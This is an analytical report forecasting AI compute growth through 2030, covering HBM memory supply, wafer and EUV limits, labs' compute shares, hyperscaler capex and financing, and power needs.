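Memory fabs take about as long to build as logic fabs. SK Hynix's M15X, which makes HBM, cost over 20 trillion won (about $15 billion), according to TrendForce. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* reported that the company began moving in equipment in autumn 2025, after two years of construction. M15X is due to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The first phase of a much larger site at Yongin starts full-scale operation in 2027, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

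SK Hynix is also bringing forward construction of the building shells at Yongin and at another new fab, M17. It will open their cleanrooms in stages and add tools as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). This protects the company from paying for idle tools, and it can expand faster later because the shells, which take the longest to build, will already be finished.

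SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and significantly more in 2027. But it told investors that more fabs would not bring a proportional increase in supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). HBM needs more processing per bit, and moving to finer manufacturing processes now adds fewer bits per wafer than it used to.

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. In October 2025 it had expected HBM supply to stay tight only through 2027. Such forecasts benefit a seller by encouraging customers to sign early, and investors were less confident. By late October 2026 the company's shares had fallen by just over half from a mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

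SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with fourteen large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements include deposits and usually run for five years. The company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 if orders still under negotiation are included.

### Memory or logic in 2027 and 2028

HBM supply for 2027 is nearly settled. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had completed much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity by August 2026. According to 鲍, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all of it, and buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they sought. SK Hynix says its customers now ask for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Customers may exaggerate their needs in a shortage, so these ratios probably overstate the gap.

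Some chip designers are switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones, which SK Hynix says is a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*. With 96 DRAM dies, a manufacturer can make eight 12-layer stacks or twelve 8-layer stacks, so the switch allows 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory, although denser dies in HBM4E can make up much of the loss. The switch also requires more base dies and more packaging work. It makes sense only for a designer that expects to have processor dies for the extra accelerators.

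Another possible reason for the switch is that Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggled to reach with good yields, and shorter stacks are easier to make. But this also points to memory as the problem.

Suppose the number of AI chips grows 1.45-fold in 2027, in line with their logic wafers, and each chip keeps the same amount of HBM. If HBM's area per bit also rises from three to four times that of ordinary memory, HBM will need 1.9 times as much wafer area as in 2026. The increase equals 28% of the area that ordinary memory used that year. New fabs can provide some of the extra area, and phone and PC makers will probably receive less DRAM than in 2026, but AI servers need much of the remaining ordinary memory.

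Memory is therefore more likely than logic to limit AI chip production in 2027, but not by much, because TSMC's N3 lines are also full. The two limits look closer in 2028. Yongin will add memory supply, and memory makers can divert more from consumer devices, while TSMC will have new N3 fabs and more than twice its 2026 N2 capacity. The largest uncertainty is Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin that SemiAnalysis expected to carry about four times as much HBM. That would make memory the tighter limit again unless Nvidia trims the design.

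Cutting a chip's memory does not lower its H100e rating. Designers can respond to an HBM shortage by making chips with less memory, so the shortage will reduce the H100e total less than it reduces the capacity to run agents. They cannot save on logic in the same way, because a chip with less processor silicon also performs fewer operations.

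## The leading labs' share of AI compute, and its cost

Shortages of wafers, lithography machines and memory hold back the industry as a whole. A single lab can still outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips:

growth of a lab's compute = growth of the world's compute × growth of the lab's share

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and a lab's share rises from 10% to 16%, the lab's compute quadruples. The rise in share requires no extra wafers. Anthropic gained some of its share in 2026 by renting capacity from xAI. According to Epoch AI, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. More often, a lab signs up for a large part of the new capacity that cloud companies are building. The labs inside Google and Meta can also gain compute when their parent companies move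 chips from advertising.

### What each lab has

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five labs with the most compute probably had under half.

The OpenAI estimate starts from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so You assumed that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the conversion. Including its part of the servers and networking, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. With three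 Hoppers for every two Blackwells, a megawatt runs about 945 H100e:

1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW = about 1.8 million H100e

The full model, which includes some older chips, gives 1.74 million. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. If they cover the whole site, OpenAI's compute could be up to 30% lower than the estimate.

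Epoch AI's second method starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that implies 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method, or 4.5-fold by the power method. The world's stock tripled that year, so by the spending method OpenAI's share hardly rose.

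In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extended the estimates to five labs. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100e were running worldwide.

| Lab | H100e at end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
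| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together have about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 18%, which is within You's range. If the total in operation is 12 million H100e, the lower estimate, the five labs' share is just over half.

The other labs' figures are less certain than OpenAI's. Anthropic's comes from a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than Blackwell. Epoch AI knows that Google's cloud business gets about half of the company's AI compute, but it guesses that DeepMind uses 35% of that half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total.

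Much of the remaining compute runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on sites such as Instagram. Smaller AI developers and companies that run freely available models use a lot of it too.

### When the extra share runs out

You illustrates the limit with two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute grows four-fold a year and the world's three-fold, so their share grows by a third each year:

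share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Year | Labs' share of all compute | Share of that year's new compute they need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The leading labs' share of AI compute passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. By then they are taking almost every new chip, and in the sixth year they would need 26% more chips than the world makes. From that point their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

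The real limit probably comes earlier. The world's compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic start from a combined 18% of it and keep quadrupling their compute each year, they reach about 65% at the end of 2028, and quadrupling again the next year would take more chips than the industry adds. They seem to be on this path so far. You cites outside forecasts that give each of them 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which he converts to roughly another four-fold increase in H100e.

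The labs are also unlikely to get all the remaining compute. Cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers for years ahead. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta would give up a lot by renting out the chips that run them.

### What four-fold growth would cost

While a lab's share is rising, its compute can quadruple even if the world's spending on chips grows much more slowly. Once the share stops rising, the whole industry has to buy compute at the lab's growth rate:

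growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

You's assumption is that chips give about 30% more compute per dollar each year, below the recent rate of 49%. At these rates, four-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49) to 3.1-fold (4 ÷ 1.3) a year. The table starts from capex of $1 trillion in 2027.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in capex needed | Capex in 2030 |
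|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.7–3.1× | $19–29 trillion |
| 3× | 2.0–2.3× | $8–12 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7–1.9× | $5–7 trillion |

The spending in the top row would equal about a sixth to a quarter of today's world economy. According to You's analysis, such growth is possible only if AI itself makes the economy grow dramatically faster. The bottom row is close to recent history, when capex grew by 70% a year and additions of compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

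Most of this capex comes from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Labs mostly rent from them, and their rent helps pay for the hyperscalers' capex, so adding the two together would count some spending twice. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). A TrendForce forecast that also includes Oracle and four Chinese companies is for $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

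Some of this money is not spent on AI. Amazon's cloud unit, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter. Even so, AI spending is now large enough to show up in national accounts. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The labs' spending on compute is growing faster than the hyperscalers' capex. It is growing four-fold a year at Anthropic and three-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Part of the increase has bought no extra compute, because the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026.

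### The case that money runs out first

A company can pay for capex from its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that this cash flow was growing about 23% a year at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle combined, while their capex was growing 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

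In the first nine months of 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion and brought in $542.9 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. This was the first time their spending had exceeded what they brought in, in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI's projection of the trend had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year, but in the third quarter of 2026 both already spent more than they brought in. A European Commission fine and a large purchase of parts for TPU systems worsened Alphabet's figures for that quarter. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

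The companies covered part of the difference by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. With few buybacks left to cut, the money for further growth has to come from investors or higher income. The five raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares.

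How much more they would need depends on how fast capex grows. If spending per wafer stays the same, capex has to grow 40% to 50% a year to buy all the AI logic wafers that the fabs are likely to make. Faster growth would mostly push up prices, while slower growth would leave some wafers unsold. The table starts from $750 billion of capex and $740 billion of cash flow in 2026, and assumes that cash flow keeps growing at its trend rate of 23%.

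| Year | Operating cash flow | Shortfall if capex grows 45% a year | Shortfall if capex grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $910 billion | $180 billion | $360 billion |
| 2028 | $1,120 billion | $460 billion | $1,050 billion |
| 2029 | $1,380 billion | $910 billion | $2,310 billion |
| 2030 | $1,690 billion | $1,620 billion | $4,570 billion |

In about five months of 2026, the five companies raised more than enough to cover the first shortfall, in 2027. The later shortfalls are much harder to cover. On the 45% path, by 2030 the companies would have to raise almost as much outside funding as they earn from operations.

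Accounting rules delay much of the effect of this spending on profits. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years, so a $60 billion purchase takes $60 billion from its cash at once but only $10 billion a year from its profits. Ehsan quotes Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan as saying that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]". If Schilsky is right, investors may tolerate cash shortfalls until the annual charges build up.

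The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt would lower the total to about $6 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three smaller cloud companies. They have no income from businesses such as search or online retail to spend on chips, so they run short of capital long before Google or Amazon does.

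Anthropic, for example, is exposed to this risk because it has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Most of its customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice, and contracted future revenue was only about $10.8 billion in June, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A fall in demand would also hurt the cloud companies, because Anthropic has pledged at least $390 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

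### The case that revenue will pay for it

The 23% trend in cash flow may be too low, because it mostly predates the boom in AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Cloud companies receive much of this money as rent. Google Cloud's revenue was 103% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

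By a rough calculation, the two labs' revenue is growing by roughly the right amount to support $1 trillion of capex. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical capex on servers and network equipment, which last six years, and 35% on data centres, which might last 20. If the industry divides $1 trillion in the same way, it has to recover about $125 billion a year for the first six years, before interest and running costs. The two labs' annual revenue rose by $75 billion in about eight months. However, the labs also have to pay staff and other costs, and each larger year of capex adds a larger amount to recover each year.

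Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its compute costs. Tully reports that in the second quarter it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Serving customers accounted for only $2.4 billion of compute spending in the first half of the year, so most of the compute went to developing new models. Anthropic could cut that work if it ran short of money, but it would still owe rent on the chips it no longer needed.

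The margin depends on revenue continuing to grow very fast. If compute spending keeps growing four-fold a year but revenue growth falls to three-fold, revenue per dollar of compute spending will fall from $2.08 to $1 in about two and a half years. You and Bye see tentative signs of a slowdown. The labs' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again, which is still very fast growth. The dates and amounts are uncertain, and the combined total mixes two accounting methods. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

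Anthropic can cover losses for a time. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing in November, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together, these sums would pay for about five years of compute at the current rate of spending, even with no revenue. The money would last a year and a half if the compute bill kept quadrupling each year.

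Labs can also fund compute with debt backed by rent they have promised to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments repaying the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres, with similar support from Google.

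Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. The deals support this for 2026 and 2027 but are weaker evidence for later years, because investors were lending mainly on Broadcom's credit. Only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt had no backing from Broadcom, and investors wanted 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom could owe several hundred billion dollars if the labs failed.

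### Which limit comes first

So far, buyers have been able to afford more chips than the industry could supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about ten-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to four-fold. Rents for AI chips have risen, which suggests that buyers are not short of money. In October Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

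The limits set by money and silicon look closer together in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four largest spenders to increase their spending by 37%, to about $1 trillion, while TrendForce expects 60% growth for a wider group. Buying the fabs' output of AI wafers would require spending to grow 40% to 50%. Memory is also likely to be short, and higher memory prices will take up some of the money without adding compute. Silicon and memory are therefore more likely than money to limit AI compute through 2027.

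From 2028, whether money or chip supply limits growth depends mainly on the labs' revenue. If revenue keeps tripling each year, hyperscalers can probably pay for every wafer that the fabs can turn into AI chips, and chip supply will remain the limit. If revenue growth falls below about 50% a year, hyperscalers would need more outside funding than investors have ever provided, and money would probably run short first. Such a slowdown seems quite possible by 2029, since no company of this size has kept up such fast growth.

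AI compute would keep growing even if capex stopped rising. If capex stayed at its 2026 level and compute per dollar improved by 30% a year, additions would rise from 33 million H100e in 2026 to 43 million in 2027 and 56 million in 2028. The total stock would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

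## What the factors allow through 2030

AI chip designers will probably sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, which would bring the total sold by the end of that year to about 53 million. New compute would then grow about two-fold a year through 2030, with most of the slowdown after 2028. This growth rate comes from multiplying central estimates of computation per wafer, wafer output and AI's share of the wafers.

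### Three cases

The cases below count wafers at 5 nm and below, of which AI accelerators take about 21% in 2026.

Computation per wafer grows an average of 1.2-fold a year in the low case, 1.35-fold in the middle and 1.45-fold in the high. Most of the gain comes in 2027 and 2028, as Nvidia's customers move from Blackwell to Rubin. Wafer output grows 15%, 20% or 25% a year in the same three cases. Fab construction allows roughly the middle rate, but the EUV fleet alone supports only about 15% growth, so reaching 20% also requires fabs to speed up their existing machines. AI's share of the wafers reaches 45%, 50% or 60% in 2030. The share rises more slowly in 2027 than in 2028 because memory is in short supply.

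For the middle case in 2027, this gives:

growth in new compute = 1.6 × 1.2 × (26% ÷ 21%) = 2.4

| Case and year | Computation per wafer | Wafers | AI's share | Growth in new compute | New compute (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2027 | 1.35× | 1.15× | 25% | 1.8× | 61 | 110 |
| Low, 2028 | 1.25× | 1.15× | 32% | 1.8× | 110 | 230 |
| Low, 2029 | 1.1× | 1.15× | 39% | 1.5× | 170 | 400 |
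| Low, 2030 | 1.1× | 1.15× | 45% | 1.5× | 250 | 650 |
| Middle, 2027 | 1.6× | 1.2× | 26% | 2.4× | 78 | 130 |
| Middle, 2028 | 1.45× | 1.2× | 34% | 2.3× | 180 | 310 |
| Middle, 2029 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 43% | 1.8× | 330 | 640 |
| Middle, 2030 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 50% | 1.7× | 540 | 1,200 |
| High, 2027 | 1.75× | 1.25× | 28% | 2.9× | 96 | 150 |
| High, 2028 | 1.6× | 1.25× | 40% | 2.9× | 280 | 420 |
| High, 2029 | 1.25× | 1.25× | 51% | 2.0× | 550 | 970 |
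| High, 2030 | 1.25× | 1.25× | 60% | 1.8× | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the middle case, annual additions grow about 16-fold in four years, compared with 81-fold if they tripled every year. Only the high case stays close to three-fold annual growth, and only until 2028. Growth slows in 2029 in every case because the move to Rubin is complete by then and AI's share has less room to rise.

The three factors are unlikely to all be high or all be low, so the highest and lowest cases are fairly extreme. The starting figure for 2026 is an extrapolation, and an error in it would change all the amounts by the same proportion but would not affect the growth rates of new compute.

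### Would there be enough electricity?

The cases describe how much compute chip supply allows, but running those chips would take far more power by 2030. A Rubin chip draws up to 2,300 watts and counts as about 8.8 H100e, which is about 260 watts per H100e. If chips account for half of a data centre's power, each H100e needs about 520 watts. The middle case's additions in 2028 would then need about 93 gigawatts, compared with about 30 for all the chips sold in 2026. If chips in 2030 do 1.5 times as much work per watt as Rubin, that year's additions would need about 190 gigawatts.

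Supplying 190 gigawatts for new chips in one year would be very hard, even with the chips spread around the world. The United States had about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to Epoch AI's study from that year, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Between 2000 and 2010, a period of rapid construction, the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year.

Patel's lithography estimate also suggests that an outcome between the low and middle cases is more likely for 2030 than the middle case. On his figures, if AI gets half of all EUV exposures in 2030, the industry can make chips for 100 gigawatts a year. The middle case needs almost twice that, so it is feasible only if a gigawatt takes about half as many exposures as he estimates. That may well be true, but the low case, at roughly 90 gigawatts, is feasible either way.

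### When AI's share stops rising

AI's growing share of wafers provides a large part of the growth in all three cases, and it can't continue for long. In the middle case the share reaches 50% in 2030, so it could at most double after that. Once it stops rising, only two factors are left:

growth in new compute = growth in computation per wafer × growth in wafers

If the two factors grow 1.35-fold and 1.2-fold a year, new compute will grow about 1.6-fold a year. It would then double every 17 months, compared with every nine months since 2024.

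Wafer output would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year (3 ÷ 1.35) to keep compute growing three-fold a year with chips improving 1.35-fold. SEMI, which counts processes at 7 nm and below as leading-edge, puts the industry's capacity at 1.16 million leading-edge wafers a month in 2026. The industry would have to add capacity for about 1.4 million wafers a month within a year, about eight times as much as it adds now, and even more the following year. If the fleet of EUV machines had to grow at the same rate, ASML would need to deliver about 445 of them in 2027, but it plans to ship 80 to 85.

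Even 1.6-fold growth a year would require further chip design gains as large as those of the H100 and Rubin. New manufacturing nodes alone raise computation per wafer only about 1.1-fold a year, which, combined with 1.2-fold growth in wafers, gives 1.3-fold growth.

### Why the stock slows later

The total stock of AI compute responds slowly to a change in sales. Suppose that additions have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and reach 100 in the latest year. The years before added 40, 16, 6.4 and so on, so the stock is about 167. If additions then stay at 100 for a year, the stock rises to 267, which is still growth of 1.6-fold. In general, after additions have grown by a factor of g each year, one flat year multiplies the stock by:

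2 − 1/g

A second year of flat sales multiplies the stock by about 1.4, and a third by about 1.3. The real figures give nearly the same result. If the industry sold 33 million H100e again in 2027, the stock would grow from 53 million to 86 million, or 1.6-fold.

Someone who looks only at the stock could therefore miss a slowdown for a year or more. The lag also softens the slowdown's effects, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall abruptly in 2029 if spending levels off.

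These figures ignore retired chips. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years' sales make up 84% of everything ever sold, so retirements hardly matter. At 1.6-fold growth, the share is 61%, and retirements matter more. Even if operators scrapped every chip after four years, by the end of 2030 the middle case would lose only the chips sold up to 2026, or about 4% of the total.

### How earlier forecasts have done

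In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing four-fold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. It expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, draws on the study.

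The study projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and leading-edge wafer production 5% to 20%. Its median estimate was that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100e for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The study assumed that one lab might get around 20% of the chips and use 80% of those for training. At those shares, 100 million H100e for one run implies a world total of about 600 million.

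The growth rates have held up well. TSMC's wafers for AI accelerators have grown about 80% a year, and SEMI puts leading-edge capacity growth at 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. But the study projected that AI would use only around 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030, and AI accelerators have probably reached that share already. The world total it implies is therefore slightly below even the low case.

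So far the constraints have come in a different order. Silicon appears to be scarcer than electricity in 2026, partly because companies have built data centres faster than the study expected. The study projected about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in the United States by 2030, while Patel estimated that the country would add 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026 alone. Power could still become the tighter limit by 2030, given how much the middle case requires.

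Dean made the most specific forecast, in April 2025:

| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Estimate or projection (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 110–150 |

Dean expected the stock to grow 4.7-fold over 2025 and 2026. It has probably grown almost eight-fold, though from a lower starting point, so the forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 now looks slightly low. This comparison tests only the hardware supplement, not the rest of the AI 2027 scenario.

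Dean's account of the constraints has been less accurate. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, because AI chips would use at most about 40% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027 even if their production doubled every year. AI's share is still below 40%, but wafers became scarce in 2026 because phone and PC chips were using most of the rest. His figures for later years, 1.25-fold growth in chip production and a 1.35-fold gain in efficiency, imply 1.7-fold growth in new compute, close to the rate above for a constant AI share.

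Nesov forecasts in *Slowdown After 2028* that growth in the compute of the largest training systems will fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year once spending stops growing. A 2,000-fold increase takes six years at the faster rate and almost 23 at the slower one.

Under the post, a commenter who split growth by supply instead of spending thought this too pessimistic. The two ended up with nearly the same number for 2028 to 2045:

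1.3 (chip production) × 1.2 (chip efficiency) = 1.56

1.1 (spending) × 1.4 (computation per dollar) = 1.54

At about 1.55-fold a year, the 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years. Nesov expected uneven growth, with investment falling sharply in the early 2030s and then recovering from a lower level. The forecast applies only if AI fails to transform the economy in the meantime, which Nesov considered possible but did not particularly expect.

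It is too early to test a forecast about the years after 2028. The spending slowdown it depends on has not begun, since the largest cloud companies were still raising their capex by more than 80% a year in late 2026. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants adjusted their assumptions during the discussion.

An essay by Epoch AI argues that growth is also likely to slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors do not want to risk a thousand-fold increase in compute all at once, so they pay for a smaller step and wait for the results before deciding on the next. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. The essay estimates that every ten-fold increase in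 a lab's compute adds about a year of delay. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the added delays would push that back to about 2035.

Events since then have gone against the essay's argument about investors. In the essay, OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, but the company expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing without waiting to see what each step earned. Rapidly growing revenue probably made this easier, since it gave investors an early sign of returns. The argument about construction has held up better, because most of the money TSMC spent on fabs in 2026 will not produce wafers until 2028 or 2029. The essay acknowledges that lead times can shrink. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical,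 but no chipmaker has done anything similar with a leading-edge fab.

Another Epoch AI report, commissioned by Google DeepMind, was more optimistic. It examined the potential bottlenecks to scaling through 2030 and found that each could probably be overcome, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. Both conclusions can be true, because a bottleneck that can be removed with enough money and time may still delay growth.

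### What market forecasts imply

Market research firms forecast revenue instead of compute, and at least one badly underestimated demand. Omdia predicted the market for AI data centre chips would grow from $78 billion in the year of the forecast to $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. By August 2026, Omdia said AI demand had exceeded the industry's ability to make and package advanced chips, and it expected the bottlenecks to last until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026).

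Newer forecasts still disagree widely. IDC (2026) expects data centre chip revenue to rise from $477 billion in 2026 to $843 billion in 2030, or about 15% a year. Futurum's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026) predicts $1.2 trillion in 2030, up from $241 billion in 2025, or 38% a year, with more of the growth in the early years.

If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute each year, IDC's forecast implies that new compute will grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and Futurum's implies 1.8- to 2.1-fold. These rates are close to the low and middle cases. The conversion is rough because both forecasts cover more than AI chips. High memory prices also inflate revenue in 2026 without adding compute. If those prices fall later, compute could grow much faster than these estimates.

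### Could AI speed up chipmaking?

If AI systems take over much of the engineering work, chips might improve faster and fabs might open sooner. Dean expected AI-assisted design to raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 to 2.4 times the H100's, instead of 2.2, mainly through specialised inference chips. He kept the effect small because he thought AI companies would use most of their automated researchers for other work.

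The effect on fabs is probably small too, at least at first. One engineer who builds AI systems for a chip fab estimates that if AI could do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, leading-edge capacity would grow 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. AI could plan construction, analyse defects and train technicians much faster. But concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, new tools need weeks or months of testing, and ASML's suppliers still have to polish mirrors. Engineers also can't perfect a process entirely by simulation, because a change in one of its thousands of steps can cause defects hundreds of steps later. They have to process real wafers, which takes months per attempt.

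The engineer thinks humanoid robots would not help much, because leading-edge fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. The engineer acknowledges that the numbers are a guess based on experience, but the physical delays are real. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* quotes C. C. Wei as saying "there are no shortcuts" to building a new plant.

If AI raised wafer growth from 20% to 25% a year starting in 2027, fabs would make about 18% more wafers in 2030 than they otherwise would. A 2027 start is optimistic because fabs already under construction determine most of the output through 2028. Better yields could help sooner, but if two-thirds of AI dies already work, even a perfect process would give a one-time increase of only 1.5 times in working dies per wafer.

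AI could make more difference in chip design. If it helped designers double the speed per transistor by 2030, on top of the gains in the middle case, the same wafers would yield twice as much computation. Chips whose design was finished in 2028 would still need several months to get through the fab and packaging, but could be on sale in large numbers by 2030. Heat and memory bandwidth would limit how useful the extra speed was.

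The argument from construction times is weaker for the 2030s, because over ten years AI and robots could help build more factories that make chipmaking tools. An early sign would be ASML tripling its yearly output of EUV machines to about 200 within two years. ASML currently plans for 110 to 122 in 2028.

### If demand falls

A moderate fall in demand might not reduce production, because customers want more chips than the industry can make. Memory buyers, for instance, typically received 60% to 70% of what they requested for 2027. If they requested only what they needed, orders could fall by 30% before any memory went unsold. The true margin is probably smaller, because buyers may have exaggerated their needs.

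A larger fall in spending would affect sales sooner than the stock. Suppose the middle case holds through 2027, and buyers halve their spending in 2028 while computation per dollar improves by 30%. The industry would sell about 51 million H100e that year instead of 180 million. The stock would still grow 1.4-fold, from 130 million to 180 million.

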